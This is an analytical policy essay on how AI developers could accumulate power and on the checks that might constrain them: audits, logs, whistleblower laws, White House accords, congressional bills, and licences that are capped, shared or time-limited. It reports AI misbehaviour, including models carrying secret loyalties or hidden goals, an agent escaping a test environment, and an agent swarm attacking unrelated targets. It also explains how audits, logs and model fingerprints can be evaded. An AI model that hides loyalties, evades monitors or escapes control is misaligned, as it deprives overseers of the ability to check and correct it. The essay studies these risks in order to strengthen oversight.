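An auditor would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour, and would still have to recognise it. The low detection rate even when the auditor knows the right name is the more worrying result, because knowing the name makes the search much narrower. But these loyalties were narrow by design. A loyalty broad enough to guide an AI through years of acquisitions might appear more often, unless the AI was also clever enough to hide it.

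Auditors do better with more access. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of interest* describes an exercise in which teams tried to find a goal that researchers had hidden in a model. All three teams with access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and training data succeeded. A fourth team, which like most outside auditors could only send the model questions, failed. The hidden goal was to exploit flaws in the model's scoring system, not to serve a person, so the result may not carry over fully. The successful teams also relied on finding the small part of the training data that revealed the goal, and a plotter would try to delete or disguise that data.

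*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) makes such comparisons easier to repeat. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. The models do not disclose their hidden behaviour when asked directly. Because the researchers know what it is, they can measure which auditing methods find it. But they can't reproduce a loyalty that a leading company's own AI has spent months concealing.

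A model may also favour its maker without anyone intending it. The research agenda describes a case at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which acknowledged the behaviour, said it was unintended, and attributed it to the model's knowledge of where it came from. So auditors who find favouritism must still work out whether anyone put it there deliberately. The agenda also cites evidence that attackers can plant harmful material in web-scale training data at modest cost, and that hidden behaviours can survive safety training. An outsider or a single employee might therefore be able to instil a loyalty in a model without the company's leaders knowing.

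Joe Kwon, Alfie Lamerton and others have called secret loyalties in AI a serious but addressable threat. Their paper inspired a research competition in July 2026 that produced *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*. The audits so far suggest that addressing the threat will require access to model weights and training records. When the developer's own leaders are the suspects, the people who might have planted the loyalty also decide whether auditors get that access.

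## Oversight of the companies and governments in control

Auditors can examine an AI's weights and training records only if somebody with power over the managers insists on it. Forethought's 2025 study of AI-enabled coups proposes several checks that would give other people a say in how a developer or government uses its AI. These checks were designed to prevent coups, but most would also restrain a developer whose AI was accumulating resources lawfully.

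| Check | Abuse it mainly targets | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by several people | One executive using the AI for a private purpose | Security staff and the software that controls access |
| Logs of internal use | A plot split into many harmless-looking requests | Reviewers inside the company, ideally with copies held outside |
| Separate teams for training and instructing | Planting a secret loyalty, or retraining an AI that refuses | Team heads and the board |
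| Whistleblower protection | Misconduct that managers conceal | Courts and labour regulators |
| Outside audits | False claims about what the AI can do or whom it serves | Auditors, and anyone who can compel access for them |
| Legislative oversight | Dangerous but lawful accumulation, and misuse by the executive branch | Committees, through subpoenas, budgets and new laws |
| Judicial review | Illegal orders by a company or an official | Judges, and the officials who carry out their rulings |

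### Checks inside the developer

Some research, such as work on detecting hidden loyalties, could also help someone plant them. Forethought suggests that AI systems might assist with such work only after several people approve it. Projects that use a lot of computing power would need more approvals, because they are more likely to produce a hidden loyalty that nobody else can detect. A developer could apply the same rule to a licensed AI's largest purchases and to any change in its spending limit.

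The number of signatures matters less than whether the people signing are independent. Suppose each of five approvers has an even chance of rejecting an improper request. If they decide separately, all five approve it about 3% of the time. If the chief executive has picked five people who always agree with one another, they approve it half the time, the same as a single approver would. A much stronger AI could also get its principal's plans approved without forging anything, by writing an excellent case for each request. Approvers who don't understand a vast investment programme would come to depend on the AI's own summary of it.

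Reviewing logs could reveal misuse that approvers miss. Forethought notes that some misuse becomes visible only over many sessions, since lobbying is usually legitimate and finding a software flaw is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it. Reviewers would look at patterns of use and compare them with each user's official duties. For a licensed AI, a complete log would also show how much its many copies had bought altogether, a total that might not be available to any single copy.

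Someone has to read the log of the AI's actions. If the AI's copies produce a million records a day, twenty people who each read 500 a day will see 1% of them. Other AI systems would have to read the rest, and if those are copies of the AI under review, they may share its loyalties. Managers could also edit the records, or have the AI do it. Sending each record to an outside body as soon as the system creates it would make later changes easy to detect, but it wouldn't reveal actions that the system never recorded.

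A principal can retrain an AI that has been built to refuse certain instructions. Separating the people who train the AI from those who instruct it addresses this weakness. Forethought wants different human teams to control different stages of development, even after AI does all the work. Several people would review the code. Engineers would take a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short string calculated from its weights that changes if anyone alters them, and keep copies in several places. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has changed the model since training. It can't show that the training was honest, and it would not reveal a hidden instruction placed in front of every conversation.

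All these arrangements fail if one chief executive can overrule every team, so Forethought says they must hold against even the most senior insiders. It recommends that testers try to plant a secret loyalty in a model and to obtain a model without safeguards, under conditions as realistic as possible. It also acknowledges that many of the measures would slow work down. Delay is an unusually serious drawback for a developer that thinks it is racing a rogue AI, and a manager who can declare an emergency could use any emergency exemption to bypass the measures.

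### Employees who speak up

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that the law offered him little protection. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter objecting to broad confidentiality agreements. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but the dangers these employees feared were not yet illegal.

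The same gap would matter for a licence to accumulate resources. Buying another power company is legal, so an employee who learned that management intended to make the government dependent on the company might have no crime to report. A useful law would also have to protect reports of specified dangers, such as a concealed capability or a secret change in whose orders the AI puts first.

Employees also need to believe that the protection will work. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her departure was unrelated to her objections. As Sayidali and colleagues note, almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation, and coworkers who see this may decide to keep quiet.

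A developer with a much stronger AI could avoid whistleblowers by having fewer employees. If 200 people know about a plot and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 98%. If AI does most of the work and only five people know, the chance falls to about 10%. The first figure is probably too high, since people who fear the same boss tend to stay silent together, but the drop would still be large. Forethought proposes that AI systems alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. OpenAI's 2025 rules barred its models from whistleblowing, and managers who feared such a report could train their models not to make one.

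### Outside auditors and the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and so does an independent outside auditor. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all three and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

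The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The promise about the board is weaker, as each company only "will aim to have" its independent committee meet by the same January date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

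These commitments mostly concern accidents and misuse by outsiders. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter computer systems in unintended ways. If the developer's licensed AI bought half the country's chip plants on management's orders, the auditor could truthfully report that every control was working. Of the accord's provisions, the board committee comes closest to limiting managers' own power, because independent directors would hear from auditors directly. But those directors owe their duties to a company that profits from accumulating resources, and the company also chooses the auditor.

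Two weeks before the signing, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others argued in a letter to Senate leaders that audits must be mandatory and independent, because voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). A legal duty would stop a company from dismissing its auditors when they found something embarrassing, but it would not give them tools good enough to examine an AI far better than their own, or stop a rich enough developer from hiring away their best staff.

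### The bills in Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

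The FRONTIER Act is the oldest and least prescriptive of the bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the original in July, with independent audits and incident reports for the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan now leads a revised version, which sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organisations for testing.

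The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, goes furthest. The sponsors published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. The act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or how much the developer puts into building new models. It could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

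Several of these provisions would do little to stop a developer from using an obedient AI to gain power. A rule about releasing models does not constrain a developer that keeps its best model for its own use. Liability for unintended actions does not cover actions that management ordered.

Three parts of the SAFE AI Act are more relevant. Evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, so officials would see the systems that managers rely on. Limits on inputs could restrict the computing power that a licensed AI used to improve itself, though probably not its purchases of mines or factories. A requirement for human oversight would keep some people in positions where they could notice a secret loyalty or refuse to help create one. But no measure in the comparison by Hashim and colleagues limits who may give a model orders or how much property it may acquire for its owner.

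Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take effect only 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. If capability doubled every six months, the pace used earlier for illustration, AI would by then be eight times as capable as when the bill became law.

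Companies are also trying to shape the rules that would restrain them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A model that obeys its developer while buying up an economy meets none of these conditions. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, and evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

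Anthropic confirmed the draft and called its contents sensible policies that it had openly advocated since June. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. The other proposals also concentrate on accidents and weapons, so the list of dangers doesn't show that Anthropic wants to protect its own power, although a company that helps define the dangers has little reason to include its own success among them.

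### When the regulator could be the next ruler

A government strong enough to restrain a company that commands a very powerful AI is also well placed to take over that AI. Each new regulatory power gives officials something to bargain with. Under a licensing law, a president could hint that approval would come faster if the developer's AI gave priority to presidential orders. Evaluators inside the company could pass what they learned to whoever appointed them.

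Withholding such powers from the government would not solve this. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to releases, so officials already have some of this leverage. A statute could limit how they use it by setting published criteria and letting companies appeal. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises due process alongside strong oversight, but due process protects the company more than the public and would not help if the president and the company's managers wanted the same thing.

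Forethought proposes dividing power within the government as well. AI developers would report their capabilities and their use of computing power to both the executive branch and legislators from all major parties, and both branches would employ people who could understand the reports. The government would not be allowed to use AI for partisan purposes, and no single person would be allowed to command enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders to autonomous weapons might have to go through officers who each controlled a small group of the weapons, or get approval from several officials, and a court might be able to veto illegal orders. The weapons would come from several suppliers and have an off-switch that did not depend on the AI's trained behaviour.

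Congress can still use its existing powers to make even one of the most important companies in AI answer to it in public. In early December 2026, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at hearings about the diversion of the company's chips to China, which he said he had not known about. Lawmakers were considering subpoenas for Nvidia's board. But a company with far better AI could prepare answers, lobby members and draft favourable amendments faster than committee staff could check them.

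Restraining a president is harder. A law that limits the president's use of AI needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. If the president's party controls Congress, its leaders may not hold hearings. Courts can strike down an illegal order, but they depend on others to bring the case and on officials to comply with the judgment. If AI systems had replaced those officials, compliance might depend on whether the systems put a court's order above the president's.

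### The dispute over military use of Claude

Private companies can also check a government's power. Forethought thinks contracts between the two are an especially promising way to divide influence, because each side could veto particularly dangerous projects. Anthropic's conflict with the US Defense Department in 2026 tested this idea before AI could do most of a soldier's work.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense, now called the Department of War, in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who leads the department, told it to include "any lawful use"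 language in its AI contracts.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) uses the court's opinion to reconstruct what followed. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and demanded that the company accept the new term within three days. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk." Three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. The restrictions also covered contractors' use of Claude for Pentagon work.

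Anthropic argued in court that the designation was arbitrary, exceeded the department's authority and violated the Constitution. The company sued in two courts because the department had relied on separate legal grounds. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, ruling that the department had "ample support" for considering Claude's continued use a national security risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the decision a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. Anthropic disagreed and was considering further review.

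Both sides had a reasonable concern about who should hold power. Anthropic's two prohibitions cover weapons that need no soldiers and surveillance that could find opponents, both of which would be very useful to someone seizing a state. A president cannot remove a limit in a supplier's contract just by issuing an order. But the department answers to an elected president, Congress and the courts, and nobody elected Anthropic. An army would also be right to worry about a supplier that could restrict its systems during a war. If the developer with a licence had the only AI capable of defending the country, many people would want the government to win this argument.

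Under "any lawful use," the law is the only remaining limit, and it offers little protection if the executive branch decides for itself what is lawful and acts before a court can review the decision.

Anthropic kept its terms but lost the department as a customer for Claude, so neither side got what it had asked for. The contract restricted only what Anthropic would take part in, so it did not limit what the department could do with another company's AI. To restrict the department itself, all the leading suppliers would have to insist on the same terms, or Congress would have to make them law.

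The department was able to exclude Claude because it could manage without Claude. If Claude had been defending the department's networks and no other AI had been nearly as good at it, ordering Claude's removal within 180 days might have been too dangerous.

### What has to come before a decisive lead

The checks inside a developer depend on people in the right jobs, so they have to be in place before AI takes over those jobs. Keeping records is even more urgent, because an auditor who arrives in 2029 can't inspect training data that nobody kept in 2027. Similarly, if someone alters a model before it is fingerprinted, the fingerprint will match the altered version. Saving data and fingerprinting models don't require the auditor to have an AI as strong as the developer's, although understanding the records later might.

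Factories also give governments an early opportunity for oversight. Forethought wants governments to monitor factories based on what they could produce rather than their owners' stated purpose, since a plant for general-purpose robots might switch quickly and discreetly to making weapons. A licensed AI could build such plants for ordinary commercial or defensive reasons. Inspectors can visit a building site while the owner still needs permits and power lines, but closing a finished plant could require force that the state no longer has.

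Subpoenas, court rulings, emergency halt orders and exclusion from government contracts depend on the government being able to punish a company that disobeys, or at least do without it. Both abilities weaken as the developer's AI accumulates resources and the state comes to rely on it for defence.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards on the way to seizing power. It still expects them to help, partly because leaders may consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity. Some checks, such as terms of service enforced by technical means, are hard for one side to remove alone. The argument about opportunity seems strong for a chief executive who would have to plan a coup, but weaker for a licensed developer, whose opportunity could grow out of years of lawful purchases that the checks gave no grounds to stop.

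Court delays favour whoever is accumulating resources. The appeals court ruled seven months after Anthropic's refusal, and about three weeks after the 180 days in the removal order had run out. Over seven months, a developer's resources would grow by half if they doubled every year, and elevenfold if they doubled every two months. A legislature could reverse this advantage by making the developer pause accumulation until the court ruled, but a pause during a real threat from a rogue AI would give up some of the protection that justified the licence.

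## Capping, sharing and time-limiting the accumulated power

Courts, auditors and legislatures become less able to control a licensed developer as it grows, so some proposals would limit its growth. They would divide the licence among several holders, cap the resources it allows and set an end date, or slow AI development enough that defenders needed fewer resources.

### Many licences instead of one

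The case for letting an aligned AI accumulate resources doesn't depend on one AI becoming dominant. In the strategy-stealing argument, 99 groups grow alongside a rogue AI that is the same size as each of them, and the argument works equally well if each group has a different owner. A developer that wants to outgrow the other careful developers as well as the rogue AI needs a reason beyond this argument.

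One possible reason is that attack may be much easier than defence. Suppose defenders need $k$ units of resources to stop an attack that uses one unit. A holder with a share $s$ of the world's resources can then overpower everybody else, even if they all defend together, whenever $ks > 1 - s$, or equivalently

$s > \dfrac{1}{1+k}$

If $k = 1$, the holder needs more than half of the world's resources to defeat everyone else. If $k = 4$, anything above a fifth is enough, so any one of four equal holders could defeat the other three by striking first. If the same resources were divided among 20 holders, no single holder could do this, but an alliance of five could. Safety would also depend on the character of 20 owners instead of four, which is Herd's worry about obedient AI spreading. Nobody knows the value of $k$, and it surely differs between hacking, drones and engineered diseases. The highest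 value matters most, because an attacker can choose the field where defence is weakest.

Spreading the licence also fails if one holder pulls far ahead. Suppose four companies are level and a fifth is three months ahead. The leader has about 23% of all five companies' combined capability if capability doubles every year, but 67% if it doubles every month. An arrangement that began with five nearly equal holders could therefore end with one stronger than the other four combined, even if everyone followed the rules.

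The holders also have to be independent of one another. Cotra points out that developers will probably train the AI systems that run rival armies in broadly similar ways. If the American and Chinese systems were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if their goals differed. Some evidence suggests that AI agents can cooperate against people's wishes. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. This incident is weak evidence about rival systems, because it involved a single swarm.

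If all the AIs obey their owners, the corresponding danger is that the owners form a cartel. Five chief executives who agree to divide the world's markets have as much power together as one who controls them all, and the public has no more say. So spreading the licence among developers protects people outside those companies only while the developers keep competing.

### Balance or time for safety

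Several equally matched companies can check one another, but Cotra warns that a tighter race leaves less slack for work on alignment and control. In OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

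A lead over rivals gives a developer both time for testing and a capability advantage. A developer three months ahead can test a model for three months before anyone catches up, while one that is level with a rival can't take even a week without falling behind. The capability advantage from the same three months is larger the faster AI improves. A modest gap is therefore a reasonable compromise while progress is slow, but it becomes dangerous when progress is fast, which is also when developers most need time for testing.

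The leader might not use its lead for safety anyway. Anthropic's Dario Amodei believes a leading company can pull others towards better practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. The evidence that a leader improves other companies' practices is mostly his own account, and he runs one of the companies that would benefit if people believed it.

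Rivals could avoid this tension by slowing down together. If five evenly matched companies all wait three months, each gets the extra time and none gains an advantage. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a test environment, "at a real competitive cost." Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company wants shared rules so that cautious laboratories are not left behind. In his September essay, Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside each company, with access like an employee's, so that rivals could believe one another's promises.

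### Selling what the company uses itself

Cotra would limit the leader's advantage more directly, by allowing a company to use a model internally only if it also let anyone buy access to it. Governments could then use the leading AI to check the leader's claims, rivals could use it for research, and courts could use it to understand mergers. If the developer's AI were planning how to acquire half the chip industry, the chip companies could ask the same AI how to stay independent.

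A developer that sold customers the same AI it used itself could still keep most of the copies. If it ran 10 million copies for itself and sold access to another 100,000, its customers would have 1% as many. It could also charge a price that only its friends would pay. A workable rule would need to reserve a minimum share of computing capacity for outside customers and include some control over prices.

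Timing would also be a problem, because researchers start using a model before they finish training it. If the company started selling each model a month after it first used it, and capability doubled every month, customers would always have a model half as capable as the company's newest one.

The biggest drawback is that dangerous abilities would spread. A model that can find flaws in any software could help a hospital repair its systems or a criminal break into them. The company could add filters that block risky requests, but then customers would no longer have the same model as the managers. A filtered model that won't analyse software flaws is little help against an unfiltered one that exploits them. Customers can also train their own models on the answers they buy, which gives similar abilities to people who have accepted no restrictions. Cotra's rule would make it harder for one company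 to dominate, but it would also make attacks by outsiders easier and mean that more people could lose control of a capable AI.

The rule might also slow the feedback loop that turns a small lead into a large one, because a company that thought a model too dangerous to sell could not use it for its own research either. But the company would also have to stop using unreleased models to find and fix software flaws before attackers had equally good AI.

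A compromise would be to sell the newest model first to approved buyers, such as rival developers, independent auditors and several governments. This would give early access to the organisations that would have to resist an overpowerful developer, while making criminals wait. But if the developer approved the buyers, it could leave out its critics, and if a president approved them, access to the best AI would become a reward for loyalty.

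Publishing a model's weights would spread power further than selling access, because anyone could then run the model on their own machines and no seller could cut them off. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in...* (Wheatley, 2026) notes that nearly all the major Chinese developers release their models' weights, while OpenAI has published only those of less powerful models and Anthropic has published none. Publication gives the strongest protection against a monopoly, but nobody can take the weights back if the model turns out to be dangerous.

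Neither selling access nor publishing weights would change who owns property. If the developer's AI has already bought the power stations, everyone else can have equally good AI and still depend on the developer for electricity.

### A project shared by democracies

Sharing control of a single project would avoid a race between several. Forethought's January 2026 note on world government sketches such a project for a scenario in which the first developer of AGI comes to rule the world. Forethought holds its recommendations weakly. It argues that taking this scenario seriously makes each of the project's features more desirable, but doesn't claim that they are the best choices all things considered.

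Governments would lead the project, because democratic institutions have more experience than corporate boards at controlling political power. This would also put the most capable AI in the hands of governments that command armies. Forethought counts on the other members of the coalition to oppose any government that became authoritarian, but they could do so only if they had real control over the project. If all the data centres were in one country, its president could order soldiers to occupy them, and the other members would have only a treaty to rely on.

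#### Who would belong

Forethought would admit only democracies to a joint AGI project. Its most practical reason is that a project governed by the whole world would require the United States to give up a great deal of power. Pushing for that might lead the United States to build AGI alone, which would carry a greater risk of autocracy.

Forethought also thinks worldwide membership would add fairly little. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people increases representation by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about one more. Even worldwide membership wouldn't represent most of those with a stake in the outcome, since Forethought counts future people, animals and digital minds among them.

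This comparison treats every tenfold increase as equally valuable. That may be sensible for moral diversity, where the first thousand people add more new views than the last billion, but it's a poor measure of fairness. If the coalition represented 800 million people, 7.2 billion would have no vote in a body that might govern them, and many of them would live in former colonies of rich democracies. The count also overstates the diversity at the top, because a board of perhaps a dozen officials would run the project, and they might have gone to the same few universities.

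The most controversial reason is that a wider vote might favor authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries that Forethought cites, 64% of people thought a strong leader or the military could govern their country well. In the countries most likely to join the project, 31% agreed. The difference is large, but 31% is still almost a third of the people whom Forethought would trust with the project. People's views on their own government are also weak evidence of how their country's delegates would vote on controlling an AI.

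#### How members would vote

Each country would have a fixed number of votes, because technology might let populations grow extremely fast after AGI. If every person had one vote, and digital people counted, a small country could create a billion of them and take control. Artificial wombs and robot carers could have a similar effect more slowly.

Giving each country one vote would also make voting power per person unequal. Forethought calculates that about 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. The US government would be unlikely to accept that.

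Forethought recognises that fixed vote shares could become unfair. Suppose the largest member has 60% of the votes and the others have 40%, in proportion to their populations. If the others then grow to nine times the largest member's population, each of its citizens would have 13.5 times the voting weight of a citizen elsewhere. More immediately, a 60% share would let the largest member win every simple majority vote alone. Requiring a two-thirds majority would force it to find partners, but would also let those partners block a decision during an emergency.

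#### Why the arrangement would be temporary

The members would agree in advance to renegotiate after a set number of years. Forethought thinks designing a good world government is very hard, and that people would do it better after more thought and with help from advanced AI. Its model is Intelsat, an international satellite consortium that operated under interim agreements from 1964 until permanent ones replaced them in 1973.

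The comparison with Intelsat is encouraging about negotiation but not about power. The United States led Intelsat, but satellites did not enable it to disarm its partners if talks failed. When the members of an AGI project renegotiate, one government might hold most of the data centres, and the AI advising them might answer to the existing board. The weaker members would do better to agree, before the project begins, on what happens if talks fail. For example, the AI could stop all new work until the members reach an agreement.

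#### What outsiders would get

Countries outside the coalition would have good reason to fear it. Forethought says they might steal the model's weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack the project to stop a world government from forming. It therefore wants them to receive major benefits from AGI and credible assurances that the project won't violate their sovereignty, although it is reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power.

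Benefits are easier to provide than assurances. A coalition with a decisive strategic advantage could withdraw medicines, money or access to its AI whenever it liked, and if it promised not to, outsiders would have only its goodwill to rely on. They would be safer with something the coalition could not easily take away, such as their own chip factories and the nuclear weapons some of them already have. But sharing factories and advanced technology would narrow the lead the coalition was supposed to use to stop others from building dangerous AI.

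If the project replaced its members' competing efforts, it would have more time for safety and so reduce the risk of a rogue AI. It would also make rule by one executive less likely than a single company or country would. But if someone did take it over, there would be no rival of similar strength to resist them.

### A licence with limits

The developer might instead receive a narrower licence to accumulate resources up to a ceiling and use them only for defence. It would have to stop on a fixed date and then return what it had gained.

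#### The ceiling

A ceiling in dollars would soon be too low or too high in an economy that was growing quickly, so a share of the world's resources makes more sense. The share must be large enough to stop a rogue AI and too small to dominate everyone else. Using $k$ again for the advantage of attack over defence, a holder that must stop a rogue AI with a share $r$ needs at least $kr$. It becomes able to overpower the rest of the world at $1/(1+k)$. A safe ceiling exists only if

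$kr < \dfrac{1}{1+k}$

The table shows the result for a rogue AI with 2% of the world's resources.

| Advantage of attack ($k$) | Share needed to stop the rogue AI | Share at which the holder could dominate | Room for a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50% | Yes |
| 3 | 6% | 25% | Yes |
| 5 | 10% | 16.7% | Yes |
| 7 | 14% | 12.5% | No |
| 10 | 20% | 9.1% | No |

When attack is much easier than defence, any single holder strong enough to defend everyone is also strong enough to rule them. Several holders could instead provide the defence together. At $k = 7$, seven developers with 2% of all resources each would have the necessary 14% between them, and none could dominate alone. They would have to share warnings and act together against a rogue AI without merging into one organisation, which would be difficult for competitors. The calculation also treats all resources as interchangeable,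 although a lead in computing power may matter much more than a lead in land.

#### Defensive uses only

A rule against attacking other people would at least forbid the clearest abuses. But some work, such as searching for software flaws, serves both attack and defence. Even purely defensive equipment can free its owner to attack. For example, a country with a perfect missile shield could threaten others without fearing retaliation.

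A private company can legally protect its own systems and those of customers who hire it, but in most countries it can't enter a stranger's data centre on the suspicion that a rogue AI is running there. Police and armies have wider powers. A company licensed to defend against rogue AI worldwide would therefore need a state's authority, which would bring back the danger of government and developer working together.

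Most of the accumulation wouldn't count as defence. The AI would earn money by selling software and spend it on factories, and a restriction on how the developer uses those factories wouldn't stop the developer from owning them.

#### The end date

A fixed expiry date would stop the holder from deciding for itself when the threat had passed. The licence should also lapse automatically unless someone outside the company renews it, because otherwise delay and deadlock would favour the holder.

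A licence's length in years is a poor measure of how much a developer can gain under it. Over a two-year term, resources that double every year grow fourfold, while resources that double every two months grow about 4,000-fold. A better licence would expire after two years or once the developer's resources had grown by a fixed factor, whichever came first.

#### Returning the gains

When the licence ended, the developer could transfer its extra data centres, shares and factories to a public trust. It would need an incentive to accept these terms, perhaps a fixed fee like those governments pay contractors. Some gains could not be returned, because engineers would remember what they had learned, the AI would have better methods, and customers would have built their businesses around its services.

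Who receives the assets matters just as much. Giving everything to the government would concentrate the power there instead. Dividing $1 trillion of shares equally among 8 billion people would give each person about $125 and spread ownership about as widely as possible. But scattered shareholders rarely control a company, so its managers might keep running the assets much as before.

### Whether anyone could make the holder give it up

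Once a developer has a decisive strategic advantage, nobody can force it to honour these terms. A $50 trillion penalty would deter a purely selfish developer from keeping $10 trillion only if it saw more than a 20% chance of paying the penalty, and a developer that can defeat every court and army would see almost no chance of that.

Some holders of this power would give it up willingly. A board might do so to keep its word, or because it fears that one of its own members would otherwise seize everything. Forethought mentions that holders could publish the models or give the weights to political leaders. Publishing would give superintelligence to ruthless people as well as decent ones, and political leaders might be less willing to give up the power than the original holders were.

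A more promising idea is to prepare the transfer before the power exists. The developer could train its AI to accept a different principal from the expiry date, such as trustees chosen by several countries. From that date, the AI would be corrigible towards the trustees and would refuse if the old managers told it to carry on. The managers could retrain it before then, so other people would have to control its training from the start. The trustees could also hold a key that the data centres need to run. These precautions work while the developer depends on people and equipment outside its control, but a licence to accumulate is designed to reduce that dependence.

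The licence therefore has to expire before the advantage is decisive. In the earlier example of two economies with accelerating growth, the leader starts at twice the follower's size. If the licence expired at time 2, the leader would be 2.7 times as large, and a coalition of others might still be able to enforce its terms. At time 4.9, the leader would be 51 times as large. But at time 2 the lead would seem to have barely grown, so an extension would look most harmless then. Ending the licence early could also leave people without a strong enough defence if the rogue AI was still growing.

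### Limits on how capable AI becomes

A reader of Cotra's essay asked whether people could avoid these trade-offs by preventing AI from becoming as good as humans at AI research. If every developer kept to such a limit, a rogue AI would start weaker and defenders would have less reason to accumulate resources. The leading companies proposed milder limits in November and December 2026.

#### OpenAI's shared thresholds

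Altman and Brockman set out two principles. The first, quoted in Downes's (2026) commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people." These limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. The second is that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. According to Constantin, the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

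Unlike most safety proposals, a limit on AI relative to human ability applies even to AI that works as intended. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes OpenAI's warning that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." A principal who can't understand their AI's investment programme already has that problem. Such a limit would help keep the principal in charge, and would help the regulators, auditors and rivals who need to understand what the AI is doing for its principal.

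But OpenAI does not say where the lowest limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, because OpenAI also published data that could support a limit, but it has not yet committed anyone to a specific number.

#### Measuring capability by prediction

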